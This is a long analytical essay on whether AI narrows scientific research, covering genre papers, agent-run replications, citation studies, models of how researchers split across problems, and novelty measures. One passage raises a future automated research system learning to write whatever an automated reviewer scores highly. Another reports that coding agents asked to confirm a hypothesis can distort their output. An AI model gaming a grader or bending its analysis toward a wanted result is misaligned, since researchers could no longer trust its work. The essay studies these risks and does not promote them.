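Farrell notes that science is both a way of making discoveries and a system for employing people. These purposes mostly align, but discovery is unpredictable and scientists want dependable careers. So when someone finds a kind of paper that gets past peer reviewers, others copy its method, type of data and way of arguing that the result matters, and the copies eventually form a genre. Musicians similarly borrow the beat and themes of an unexpected pop hit.

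His example is the survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a question or story and compare their answers. Half the respondents might read that a new railway would create jobs, and the other half that it would raise taxes. Because chance decides who reads which version, researchers can attribute a clear difference in the answers to the wording. This became valuable when political scientists followed economists in demanding good evidence of cause and effect, which is expensive and difficult to get in the real world. Journals receive so many papers that editors and reviewers tend to reject them, and a survey experiment at least offers a causal explanation. Farrell thinks that some of these papers are good but that most add little to what anyone knows about politics. He calls his own view "highly tendentious" and accepts that many colleagues may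 reasonably disagree.

Farrell calls LLMs "machines for detecting and reproducing genres". He compares them to the Yugoslav singers in Albert Lord's book *The Singer of Tales*, who built each performance of an epic out of stock phrases and episodes. Farrell thinks many academic papers are also variations on common themes, which would explain why LLMs can produce them. He adds that LLMs are poor at producing useful novelty or recognising it in their training data. If he is right about both, then the more scientists use LLMs as they do now, the more research will address popular questions in popular ways.

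His example was Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, who had just suggested that Claude Code would let one academic write thousands of empirical papers a year, "especially survey experiments or LLM experiments". The next day Hall published Claude Code's replication and extension of one of his own papers.

The original paper examined whether mailing every registered voter a ballot affects turnout or the parties' shares of the vote. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had made the switch at different times, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in counties that switched and subtracts the change over the same period in counties that did not. If turnout rose by five points in counties that switched and three points elsewhere, they would credit the policy with two points. Hall lists the agent's steps in Roots of Progress' *AI is already 10x-ing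 academic research. How do we get to 100x?*. It collected newer election results from the three states, added census figures for the voting-age population and identified the election in which each county first used the policy. It then merged these with the original data for 1996 to 2018 and wrote and ran the analysis. The original had taken months of work. The new version took less than an hour and cost about ten dollars, according to Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*.

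Graham Straus then checked the work by hand, independently of Hall. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) concluded that the agent had extended the main results remarkably well with very little supervision. They thought a person would probably have made the same kind of small mistakes.

This supports part of Farrell's argument, since an agent can evidently produce competent work of a familiar type. But a reader of his newsletter objected that Hall's instructions were longer than the paper, that the data were already in known repositories, and that no journal would have published the result. Hall could write such full instructions because he had done the study before. Assembling a paper that looks new is harder. In January, Farrell thought Claude Code was not yet good at this but soon would be.

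Hall has also pointed out that AI cannot increase the supply of natural experiments, such as counties that happen to change their voting rules at different times. Survey experiments and experiments on LLMs have no such limit because researchers create the data themselves. This difference strengthens Farrell's case because automation could multiply these two kinds of study fastest, while many more people analyse the same few natural experiments.

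The *Nature* data provide little evidence on any of this because, as Farrell notes, they come from the natural sciences and cover explicit uses of AI, such as data analysis, but not help with writing. AI-augmented papers are over-represented by 18.6% in the most highly cited quarter of journals, which fits the copying step because it gives ambitious scientists a reason to imitate them. But those journals may simply be choosing better papers. Newer data on automation would not settle much yet either. In Anthropic's survey, 81% of social scientists had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, so few published papers can have come from agents like Hall's. There is separate evidence on whether papers have grown more alike since ChatGPT.

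Farrell answers his own argument in several ways. Genres have value because science needs some coordination, and replication is important work that brings little prestige, so handing it to Claude Code fills a gap. He also denies that a monoculture is inevitable. Autotune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch, has probably made pop music blander on average, but musicians have also used it to do strange and interesting things. He also cites the *Nature* study itself, which used a simple language model to reveal patterns in science that nobody could have seen fifteen years ago. The study also counts against the claim that AI creates an illusion of exploratory breadth, because scientists used AI to find the narrowing that this illusion would hide.

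The weakest step in the argument is the claim that LLMs are poor at novelty. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026) ("AI is turning research into a 'scientific automaton': what are the side effects?") reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten mathematical problems, each with a computer-checkable proof. The worry about popular questions can therefore no longer be based on a general inability to produce anything new. It is still a reasonable worry, though, because answering a question that people have already posed is different from thinking of a new one.

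A kind of paper might also lose its value once AI makes it easy to produce. A survey experiment helps a career only while journals accept it, and editors may lose interest when anyone can produce one in an afternoon. Whether that happens depends on what journals and universities choose to reward.

### AI as the subject of research

Science could also narrow because so many researchers want to study AI, whether or not they use it as a tool. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026) say the rush to study AI is crowding out other topics and methods in the behavioural sciences.

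Crowding out is plausible because researchers' time, grants and journal space are limited. A psychologist who spends two years studying how people respond to chatbots cannot spend those years on grief or addiction. Methods may change along with topics, since testing a chatbot is much quicker than recruiting and observing people. Farrell also worries that social scientists will create a new genre of article in which LLMs stand in for public opinion, which would make the models' output their data.

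Hao and colleagues did not set out to measure this, and their data may mix papers that study AI with papers that use it as a tool. Their classifier gives a lot of weight to terms such as "large language model", so a medical paper that tested how well ChatGPT answers exam questions could count as AI-augmented even if the researchers used AI for nothing else. If many papers since 2023 are like this, some of the clustering in the generative era could come from AI's popularity as a subject.

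On the other hand, behavioural scientists ought to take an interest when a new technology changes how people work, learn and talk to one another. A growing share of papers on AI also does not prove that other subjects have lost anything, because the total number of papers can grow too. The label "AI" is also broad, and studies of political persuasion, children's trust and loneliness may have little in common except that each involves a chatbot. Showing that AI crowds out other work would require evidence that researchers or money had left particular subjects for AI, or that journals had become less willing to publish work on anything else.

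### One workflow, many datasets

Xizhe Zhang of Nanjing Medical University wrote the June opinion article in *Nature* that linked AI to a drop in collaboration. As בליזובסקי reported, Zhang sees two opposite futures. AI could bring about a scientific renaissance by helping researchers cross between fields. Or it could produce a "diffuse monoculture", in which laboratories around the world use the same tools to run one workflow over many datasets, producing similar studies.

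Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that takes a table of patient records, tries a standard set of models, keeps the one that predicts best and writes up the result. Researchers could run it on heart failure, then kidney disease, then depression, and another hospital could do the same with its own records. Every paper might be correct and cover a different illness, but all of them would be about how well a model can predict an outcome from the records, not what causes the illness or what the records leave out.

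A field could easily look broad by the *Nature* study's measure when its methods had become almost identical. Papers on heart failure and depression, for example, could lie far apart on the map, despite some shared vocabulary, even if the same workflow had produced both.

The star-shaped citation pattern around AI-augmented papers fits Zhang's description better, since many groups applying one published method to unrelated datasets would produce it. But any widely useful technique would also produce it, and the study did not examine whether the citing papers used the same workflow.

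Some systems now automate the whole process. The Huxiu essay, by a professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes one called FARS, from the Shanghai company Analemma. In its first public run, which began in February 2026, FARS worked for 228 hours and wrote 100 short papers about AI. Its makers had an automated reviewer from Stanford score them by the standards of ICLR, a leading AI conference. The average was 5.05, compared with 4.21 for human submissions to the 2026 conference and 5.39 for the papers it accepted. The essay compares FARS to a production line with a quality check at the end. FARS does not learn from its scores, but a future system that did would learn to write what the automated reviewer rates highly. The essay's larger objection is that such systems search only within the existing literature, so they can fill its gaps quickly but cannot supply concepts from outside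 it.

Running one workflow over many studies can also make science more reliable, which is the best reply to the worry about pipelines. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a workflow that retrieves a published paper's data and code, recreates the software it needs, runs the analysis and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. They applied it to 384 studies sampled from the quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published between 2010 and 2025. Uniformity helps here because it lets researchers compare results across studies, and few people would have checked so many papers by hand. *Can AI vibe research replace social science?*, Grossmann's podcast interview with Hall, presents a choice between more low-quality papers and lower barriers to replication, but science could well get both.

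Using the same agent also does not always mean using the same method. Vaughan (2026), in *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, describes an experiment in which Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each run an open-ended statistical analysis 20 times. They titled their paper *Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable*, meaning that the agents varied their methods and still reached consistent results, but their interpretations were less dependable. Vaughan warns that asking an agent to confirm a hypothesis can distort its output without the researcher noticing.

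The agents also differed in accuracy when Alizadeh and colleagues asked them to reproduce published results. In 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers, Claude Code succeeded 93.4% of the time and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Newer versions probably do better, but even a small error rate matters more when a whole field relies on one agent. If every laboratory used the same agent to do its analyses and to check other people's, the checks could miss mistakes that the agent made consistently.

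## The case that the reward system is at fault, and what its holders would change

Scientists may crowd into the same topics because their careers depend on it. Universities and funders rewarded steady output on safe subjects long before most scientists used AI, and on this view AI has made those rewards easier to earn. Hao and colleagues describe their results as a conflict between individual and collective incentives. As Zhao (2026) reported in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, Evans thinks scientists must reckon with how AI has changed incentives. He wants AI-enhanced work to create new fields "rather than just turning the thumbscrews on old questions".

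Farrell attributes the genres of paper he describes to the same career pressures. Evans, Requarth and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with how those pressures affect the problems scientists choose and the progress they make.

### More papers without more progress

*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, begins with what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress seems to have held steady or slowed. In 1970, about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries dated from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only half did. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although they had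 taken far more people and money.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that all these measures have flaws. Nobel committees may be taking longer to recognise good work. The share of papers that score as disruptive has also fallen, but the AlphaFold paper did not score as disruptive. This is also a problem for Hao and colleagues, who use disruption scores as evidence that AI seldom opens new fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor think science may be slowing down partly because it produces so many papers. Johan Chu and Evans had argued that when a field publishes more than its members can read, they rely on work that is already famous, and an unusual paper is likely to go unnoticed. This gives scientists a reason not to write unusual papers.

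Hiring gives scientists another reason to avoid risky projects. Progress is hard to measure, so universities count papers and grant money, and a risky project may yield only one paper after years of work. The physicist Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize, said he would not be productive enough to get a job in modern academia. In biomedicine, Rzhetsky and colleagues found that experiments increasingly concentrate on molecules that scientists already consider important. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to speed up publication with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

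Requarth gives figures for the pressure on researchers. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, approves around 19% of grant applications. Scientists in the United States spend roughly 45% of their time on administration, according to a former official of the National Institutes of Health, and are on average 45 when they win their first major independent grant. In a 2015 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% said that projects expected to produce quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Requarth argues that researchers under this pressure choose safe projects, and that faster tools will only help them complete more of these.

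These figures show that scientists are under pressure, but not that the pressure narrows what they study. Showing that would require comparing similar scientists under different rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that researchers are far from agreeing on why progress has slowed.

The career reward for using AI may also be smaller than they assumed. In June 2025 they wrote to two US senators who had asked for ideas on accelerating science. The letter, Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), calls the incentives to adopt AI overwhelming and cites figures from the 2024 preprint, including a four-year head start in becoming a team leader. That head start shrank sharply in the *Nature* version, and the gain in output was small among scientists matched on their early records. Still, a young scientist who has heard that AI users publish three times as much may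 adopt AI for that reason, whether or not AI causes the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how solving problems can harm a field. When he was young, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main results in the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry. Other mathematicians then left the subject, though plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston's papers were hard to follow, which discouraged newcomers. Mathematicians also earn credit by proving theorems, and he had already proved the best-known ones in the subject, so it offered them little. AI could empty fields in the same way if it solved their famous problems and nobody had a reason to understand the solutions.

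A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the industry leaders it opposes were making predictions about very different systems. The objection is fair to those leaders, and AI has since produced new mathematics. But more capable AI makes Thurston's experience more relevant, because it would solve more of the problems that bring mathematicians credit.

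### What happened when journals went online

Evans had previously studied whether the internet narrowed science. After a student asked him how it had changed research, he found that most existing work was about faster searching. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) examined 34 million articles, using citations from 1945 to 2005 and records of which journal issues were online between 1998 and 2005. He found that scholars shifted towards citing recent work and fewer journals. They also cited 14% fewer distinct articles for each additional year of a journal's issues available online, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing. The total number of citations did not fall. The National Science Foundation, which funded the work, reported in *Research Publications Online* (2008) that the pattern was strongest in the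 life sciences and weaker in business and law.

Evans's explanation, quoted at length in the blog post *Impact of Online Journals on Citation Rates* (2008), is that people browse in print but search online. Someone looking for an article in a bound volume turns past others on unrelated subjects and may read one, whereas a search engine skips them. Links between articles also show researchers what their colleagues cite, and they follow those choices because they treat them as a sign of quality. Evans concluded that poor indexing had been one of the chief virtues of print libraries.

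Others thought the same pattern might be an improvement. Phil Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that science is supposed to reach consensus and move on, so ignoring more of the literature might be efficient. Stevan Harnad, in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research*, suggested that scholars had previously cited whatever their libraries could afford, and could choose the best once they could read everything. Citation counts cannot show whether the neglected articles deserved to be read.

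Several researchers disputed the pattern itself. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations had been spreading out. In medicine, the most cited 24% of papers from 1990 received 80% of the citations, but for papers from 2005, that share was spread over the most cited 33%. But they had no data on which articles were online, so citations could have spread out for other reasons while online access slowed the trend.

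Researchers at Google found similar trends. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) reports that between 1990 and 2013, scholars increasingly cited older articles. According to *Rise of the Rest* (2014), journals outside the ten most cited in each subject received 27% of citations in 1995 and 47% in 2013. Part of that increase could come from growth in the number of journals, since ten journals would then be a smaller share of the total.

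Whether citations have become more concentrated depends partly on how one counts papers that nobody cites. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, tried several methods on papers from 1980 to 2020. Concentration fell by 5% to 8% when they included uncited papers. It rose by 4% to 7% when they started from reference lists, as Evans had, and left uncited papers out. The share of papers still uncited after ten years had dropped from 34% to 11%, and many papers that would once have had no citations now had one or two. A count that leaves out uncited papers therefore includes more barely cited papers over time, which makes citations look more unequal.

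The economists McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, tested the effect of online access more directly. They tracked citations to 100 economics and business journals and collected by hand the date each volume went online. Volumes go online in particular years and at particular ages, so an ordinary trend in citations can look like an effect of access. McCabe and Snyder came close to reproducing Evans and Reimer's 2009 estimate that online access raised citations in these fields by 26%, but the effect disappeared when they controlled fully for the year and the age of the volume. They criticised the 2008 study for the same weakness, and found that its source for online dates omitted the early years and JSTOR, a major archive of journals. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that they had refuted Evans's claim about concentration. That overstates what the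 disappearance of the 26% effect shows, because the estimate concerns how many citations articles receive, not how unequally scholars distribute them.

Boppart and Staub (2012), in *Online accessibility of academic articles and the diversity of economics*, used the same staggered arrival of journals online to study what each new article drew on. They looked at 50 economics journals from 1991 to 2009. When more of the literature relevant to an article was online, its references came from parts of economics that were less connected by citation, and the article itself covered more fields. This is compatible with Evans's finding, because every economist could draw on a wider range of work while economists as a group converged on the same articles. The *Nature* study found a similar combination of wider paper families and a narrower range of work overall.

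The 2008 study is therefore weak evidence that technology had already narrowed science. It also supports a different mechanism from Requarth's. Evans's online readers follow one another because they take popularity as a sign of quality, and they might do so even if nobody counted their papers.

### How researchers divide themselves among problems

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that sensible choices by individual scientists can add up to a bad choice for science. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so all the chemists use them and, Kitcher writes, "are still working on the problem." The community would have done better if some had built models, in case X-rays did not work.

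Kitcher describes each method with a function for the chance that it succeeds when n people use it. In one version this is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly effort pays off. If N chemists are available and only one of the methods can succeed, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

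Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the chances of finding the structure with unlimited effort are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance is about 60%. Under the formula, 57 chemists use X-rays and the other 43 build models, which raises the chance to 83%.

Kitcher's chemists choose between methods for one problem. To see how AI might affect the choice between problems, suppose that 100 researchers each choose between problem A, which has plenty of data, and problem B, which has little. Each person on A has a 0.05 chance of solving it, and each person on B has a 0.02 chance. If anyone solves a problem, everyone who worked on it shares the credit equally. These numbers are invented for illustration.

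The chance that at least one of n people solves A is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If researchers go wherever they expect the most credit, 66 end up on A and 34 on B. A then has a 97% chance of being solved, and each person working on it can expect 0.0146 of a problem's credit. B has a 50% chance, and each person working on it can also expect 0.0146, so nobody gains by switching.

But moving one person from A to B would lower the chance of solving A by 0.2 percentage points and raise the chance of solving B by 1 point. The best split is 41 on A and 59 on B. Too many people choose A when they follow their own interest, because someone who joins a crowded problem mostly takes credit that others would have received anyway.

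| | Self-interested split, A and B | Problems solved on average | Best split, A and B | Problems solved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 66 and 34 | 1.46 | 41 and 59 | 1.57 |
| AI doubles the chance on A | 67 and 33 | 1.49 | 29 and 71 | 1.71 |
| AI doubles the chance on both | 54 and 46 | 1.84 | 34 and 66 | 1.90 |

Now suppose AI doubles each person's chance on A to 0.10. Then 29 people could solve A with 95% probability, so the best use of AI is to free researchers for B. But when researchers follow their self-interest, one more person moves to A. The people working on A were already very likely to solve it, so AI hardly changes the credit each of them expects, and nobody has a reason to leave. The researchers get only about a sixth of the benefit AI could have brought.

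In this example, AI barely changes what people work on. The harm is that they don't spread out when they could, and a measure of how narrow research has become would capture almost none of this harm.

The result assumes that the problems are equally valuable, that each researcher works on one of them and succeeds or fails independently, and that everybody knows the odds and where everyone else is working. It also assumes that AI helps only with A. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give some support for an uneven effect, arguing that the returns to AI tools differ between fields such as data-rich biology and parts of physics where anomalies are scarce. If AI instead doubled the chances on both problems, self-interested researchers would split 54 and 46, and would be less crowded than without AI.

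Self-interest also helps in this example. If all 100 researchers ignored credit and chose the problem they were most likely to solve, they would all work on A and solve 0.99 problems on average. Competition for credit raises this to 1.46, most of the way to the best possible 1.57. Kitcher wondered whether scientists with "baser motives" might serve their community better than high-minded ones. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, later defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, arguing that it allocates researchers especially efficiently. So anyone who blames the reward system for crowding has to show that a different system would do better.

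Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found a weakness in this defence. Kitcher and Strevens had assumed that every scientist knows what all the others are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated scientists on a grid, where distance represented how easily they could communicate, and limited how far away each could see others' choices. Each scientist chose between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards. With a range of about 24 units, a scientist could see everyone. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7, nobody worked on the harder one.

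In these simulations, scientists spread out when they can see what others are working on, because Muldoon and Weisberg have them treat others on a project as competition for credit. In Evans's account of online journals, scientists with the same information converge, because they treat popularity as a recommendation. An AI tool that showed scientists where their colleagues were working could have either effect.

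Strevens's defence also leaves out the work of checking results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that rewarding only the first discoverer systematically discourages replication, and that Strevens's conclusion relies on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on both institutions and the invisible hand. If so, universities and funders can correct problems that competition creates.

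### Changing the data and the tools

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University who studies how science works, wants to build larger and better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. He told Zhao that science will not improve by "forcing a shift away from data-heavy approaches". Hao and colleagues suspect a loop in which people build large datasets for popular problems, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting advances attract more scientists to the same problems. Lin would break this loop by building datasets for other problems too. In the example, this would mean making AI useful for B as well as A, the change that reduced crowding.

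Data alone may not be enough, though, because AI-augmented papers covered less ground even among topics with similar amounts of data. New datasets could bring AI into neglected fields, but its users might still cluster within each one. Some data cannot be gathered, such as direct observations of how life began. Funders would also have to choose which neglected fields to pay for, and the loop gives them a reason to choose subjects that are already popular.

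Hao and colleagues would rather change what AI does. They found that scientists use it mainly to process data and recognise patterns, and they call for systems with more "sensory and experimental capacity". Such a system might control a telescope or choose and run the next laboratory experiment, producing new observations. The team argues that major discoveries have most often followed new ways of observing nature. Chemists and materials scientists have already used laboratory systems driven by ChatGPT to run more experiments.

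But automated laboratories could also steer scientists toward the questions that are easiest to answer. A robot that can mix and test thousands of liquids makes some chemical questions much easier to answer, but it doesn't help with a question that needs ten years of fieldwork. New instruments would widen what science can observe, but scientists would still be competing for the same jobs, and those who need papers would still have a reason to choose the easier questions.

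Yong Li, a co-author of the study, hopes that AI will develop into autonomous agents capable of scientific creativity, which could broaden science again. An agent that could propose good questions would remove one of the main limits of today's tools. But its owners would decide which proposals to pursue, and if they needed publications and grants, they might ask it for questions that reviewers already like. Evans's emphasis on incentives therefore applies to such agents as much as to simpler tools.

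### Changing what science rewards

In their letter to the senators, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should stop encouraging scientists to adopt AI, because adoption is already rapid, and should instead pay for training and quality control. Their review had found errors in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They also recommend funding "AI-resistant domains", areas where current AI methods do not apply. Evans and Crockett have likewise asked for funding reserved for work that doesn't use AI.

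Without AI, self-interested researchers in the example would choose the best split only if solving B earned them about 1.8 times as much credit as solving A. Once AI doubled the chance of solving A, B would have to earn them about three times as much. A small grant programme for neglected problems might therefore achieve little if hiring committees went on counting papers in the usual way.

It is also hard to know which fields will stay AI-resistant, since research on human behaviour still looked AI-resistant to Crockett in 2024. A funder with a list of protected subjects would have to keep revising it, and some of those subjects might be better off with AI. Funding questions because few people are working on them, whatever methods they need, might be more practical. But a question may be unpopular because it is unimportant or because nobody knows how to answer it, and reviewers would still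 have to judge why.

Hiring and promotion are harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that universities might count only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. They say earlier reforms failed because institutions are slow to change and researchers soon learn to game any new measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. True progress is also often visible only in retrospect, long after a hiring committee has made its decision.

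They see some hope in papers becoming easier to write. Some AI researchers already co-author nearly 100 papers a year, and at that rate universities can learn very little about a candidate from the number. Universities may have to stop counting papers. However, they could replace the count with something worse, such as the prestige of a candidate's university or journals, which would favour people who already have advantages. AI-assisted proposals could also make grant applications a poorer guide for funders.

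Rewarding new theories could also discourage scientists from checking old ones, work Romero thinks the present system neglects. In their letter, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for separate funding for reproducibility studies. That would pay for the checks, but young scientists who did them would still need universities to count that work when hiring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to change how people judge AI tools for science. Developers of a literature search tool usually ask whether it saves time and gives results as good as existing tools do. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how it affects a researcher's understanding, and whether widespread use would concentrate attention on already famous papers. They concede that there are no established methods for measuring either effect, and they want more money for metascience, the scientific study of science, which receives a fraction of a percent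 of research funding.

A developer could begin with a randomised trial, giving one group of scientists the new tool and another their usual search engine, then comparing the papers they read and cite. This would avoid much of the difficulty Evans and his critics had in separating the effect of online access from changes already under way. But a short trial could miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone in a field uses the same tool and each scientist's choices influence what it recommends to the others.

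## The case that the alarm goes too far

Protecting money for neglected questions makes sense only if the neglect does harm, and the *Nature* study did not measure harm. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the study's main figures in *Claims about AI and science*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and wrote that the narrowing "of course does not have to be a negative".

Cowen gave no reasons, but some can be found in other people's work. Crowding can be useful. Some studies suggest that AI papers are unusually novel, or that AI has drawn scientists to subjects they used to neglect. Some researchers have found little change in the variety of papers since ChatGPT was released.

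### When crowding pays

Whether a crowd is wasteful depends partly on how hard the problem is. Suppose each researcher has the same chance p of solving it, and n people are already at work. One more person raises the chance that somebody succeeds by

p(1 − p)ⁿ

because a newcomer makes a difference only if everyone else fails. If p is 10%, the first person adds 10 percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.0003. If p is 0.1%, the first person adds 0.1 points and the hundredth still adds 0.09. So a hundred teams on an easy problem are mostly wasted, while a hundred teams on a very hard and valuable one may be too few.

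The formula assumes that people fail independently. But a hundred teams running the same model on the same dataset will tend to fail together, so the hundredth team adds little, however hard the problem is.

Researchers working on the same problem also check one another's work. A surprising result from one laboratory is weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger if two other laboratories find it in their own samples. Hao and colleagues concede that overlap may help with replication, but they worry that science could settle on "local maxima", explanations that are better than anything similar but worse than something nobody has looked for. Their citation results also suggest that some of the overlap may be duplication that nobody uses as a check, because papers that build on the same AI paper cite each other less. Still, two teams that reach the same answer without knowing of each other have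 tested it more independently than a team that set out to confirm it, and a later reviewer can combine their results.

Economists have also asked whether research that stays close to familiar ideas slows progress. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining similar ideas usually brings a small improvement, while combining very different ideas fails more often but pays more when it succeeds. In the model, AI helps most with the distant combinations, but it helps a firm's rivals too. A successful firm has a monopoly only until the next innovation replaces its product. With AI that happens sooner, which makes risky projects less rewarding.

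Under certain conditions, firms in this model first become more adventurous as AI takes over more research tasks, then retreat to nearby combinations once automation passes a threshold. Knowledge growth can keep speeding up during the retreat because small advances arrive more often, but it can slow if firms retreat quickly enough. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that when each innovation adds less than a certain amount to knowledge, firms choose more cautious projects than would be best for society. They describe two earlier models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI favours incremental work and raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. In those models, very capable AI encourages exploration and can slow growth by spreading knowledge thinly.

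University scientists do not earn monopolies, and a model cannot establish how much crowding is too much in a real field. But the models show that research can narrow without slowing progress, so evidence of narrowing does not establish that progress has slowed.

Evans has since studied computer science, which the *Nature* paper left out. With Beichen Lu and three other researchers, he examined 7,180,635 papers published between 1990 and 2025. In *Study of 7.2 million papers*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports that the results suggest a major AI breakthrough can attract so much attention to the winning approach that fewer different ideas are left for the next one. If so, concentration helps a field at first and hinders it later. The newsletter presents this as a hypothesis and notes that the work does not show AI models improving more slowly. AI has improved very quickly while its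 researchers concentrated on one design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. So far, that counts against the expectation that crowding holds a field back.

### Are AI papers more novel?

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compares 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not. The papers date from 2004 to 2024 and come from every field, including computer science and the humanities. The team searched for AI papers by keyword, used language models to remove false matches, and dropped papers that discussed AI without using it. They sorted the rest by how scientists had used AI. "Tool" papers apply an existing AI model to a problem in the field, "adaptation" papers modify a model to suit the problem, and "foundational" papers develop new AI methods.

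Ding and colleagues measured novelty in two ways. A paper has high recombinant novelty when it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together, for example one on bird migration and one on fluid mechanics. The team marked the papers that ranked in the top tenth of their field on this measure. A paper has object novelty if its title or abstract contains a new phrase that at least one later paper also used, such as the name of a newly discovered particle.

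The team measured creativity by combining novelty with citations, reasoning that a creative idea has to be useful as well as new. They ranked every paper from 1 to 100 on each, averaged the two ranks, and called the top tenth highly creative. According to the abstract, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach that group. The detailed results range from 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of novelty and whether the team counted citations over three years or ten.

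| Percentage points likelier than papers without AI | All AI papers | Tool papers | Adaptation papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for recombinant novelty | 16.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 |
| Introduces a phrase that others reuse (object novelty) | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Top tenth for creativity, recombinant, three-year citations | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| Top tenth for creativity, object, three-year citations | 5.6 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

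These differences are large, since only about a tenth of papers can count as highly creative, and they already account for field, year, number of authors and the length of the reference list or abstract. Papers that apply ready-made AI stand out for unusual combinations, and papers that rework AI for a particular problem stand out for new terms. If AI just made scientists repeat what others had done, its users should not score well on either measure.

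The creativity scores are less impressive than they look, because half of each score is citations. A paper at the 99th percentile for citations and the 75th for novelty averages 87, ahead of a paper at the 80th for citations and the 90th for novelty, which averages 85. Everyone agrees that AI papers are cited more, so part of their advantage in creativity is just their advantage in citations. The novelty results don't have this problem.

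AI papers may also score as novel simply because they use or modify AI. A virologist who uses machine learning will probably cite computer science conferences alongside virology journals, and that combination may be unusual even if the question is routine. This could explain why tool papers do best on recombinant novelty. Someone who modifies an AI model often gives it a name, and if other researchers then use the model, the name counts as a new phrase. Before the adjustments, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused.

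Programmable Mutter objected that AI vocabulary could make unrelated papers look alike in the *Nature* study. Ding and colleagues' novelty measure could have a similar problem, because references to AI work could make ordinary papers look unusual. Both measures may partly detect the presence of AI. Ding and colleagues could check theirs by removing computer science venues from the reference lists and recalculating novelty.

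### How novel papers can form a narrow group

Even if every AI paper is more novel, AI papers could still be narrower as a group, because novelty is a paper's difference from earlier work, while breadth is how much the papers in a group differ from one another.

A group of papers can be very novel and still have a small knowledge extent, which is the largest distance from the group's centre to any of its papers. Suppose a field is mapped in two dimensions, and all earlier papers lie on a straight line from (−4, 0) to (4, 0). Five scientists publish papers on that line, at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. None is novel, but they span the field, so their knowledge extent is 4. Five other scientists use AI and publish at (−1, 3), (−0.5, 3), (0, 3), (0.5, 3) and (1, 3). All five of these papers are very novel, because each is at least 3 units from every earlier paper, but they lie so close together that their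 knowledge extent is only 1.

So Ding and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues. In the example, the AI papers have widened the field, although they are a much narrower group than the ordinary ones. When all ten new papers are taken together, the centre moves to (0, 1.5) and the knowledge extent rises from 4 to about 4.3.

People alarmed by the study can reply that the scientists who moved to AI would otherwise have studied something else. If the AI papers had replaced the two ordinary papers at the ends of the line, the remaining eight would have a knowledge extent of about 2.7, and the field would have shrunk. In its announcement, the University of Chicago makes this claim about real science, warning that AI leaves "a growing number of potentially fruitful areas unexplored". That would be a harm, but the study did not count unexplored areas or track what happened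 to them, and it remains doubtful whether AI caused the narrowing.

### AlphaFold2 and the neglected proteins

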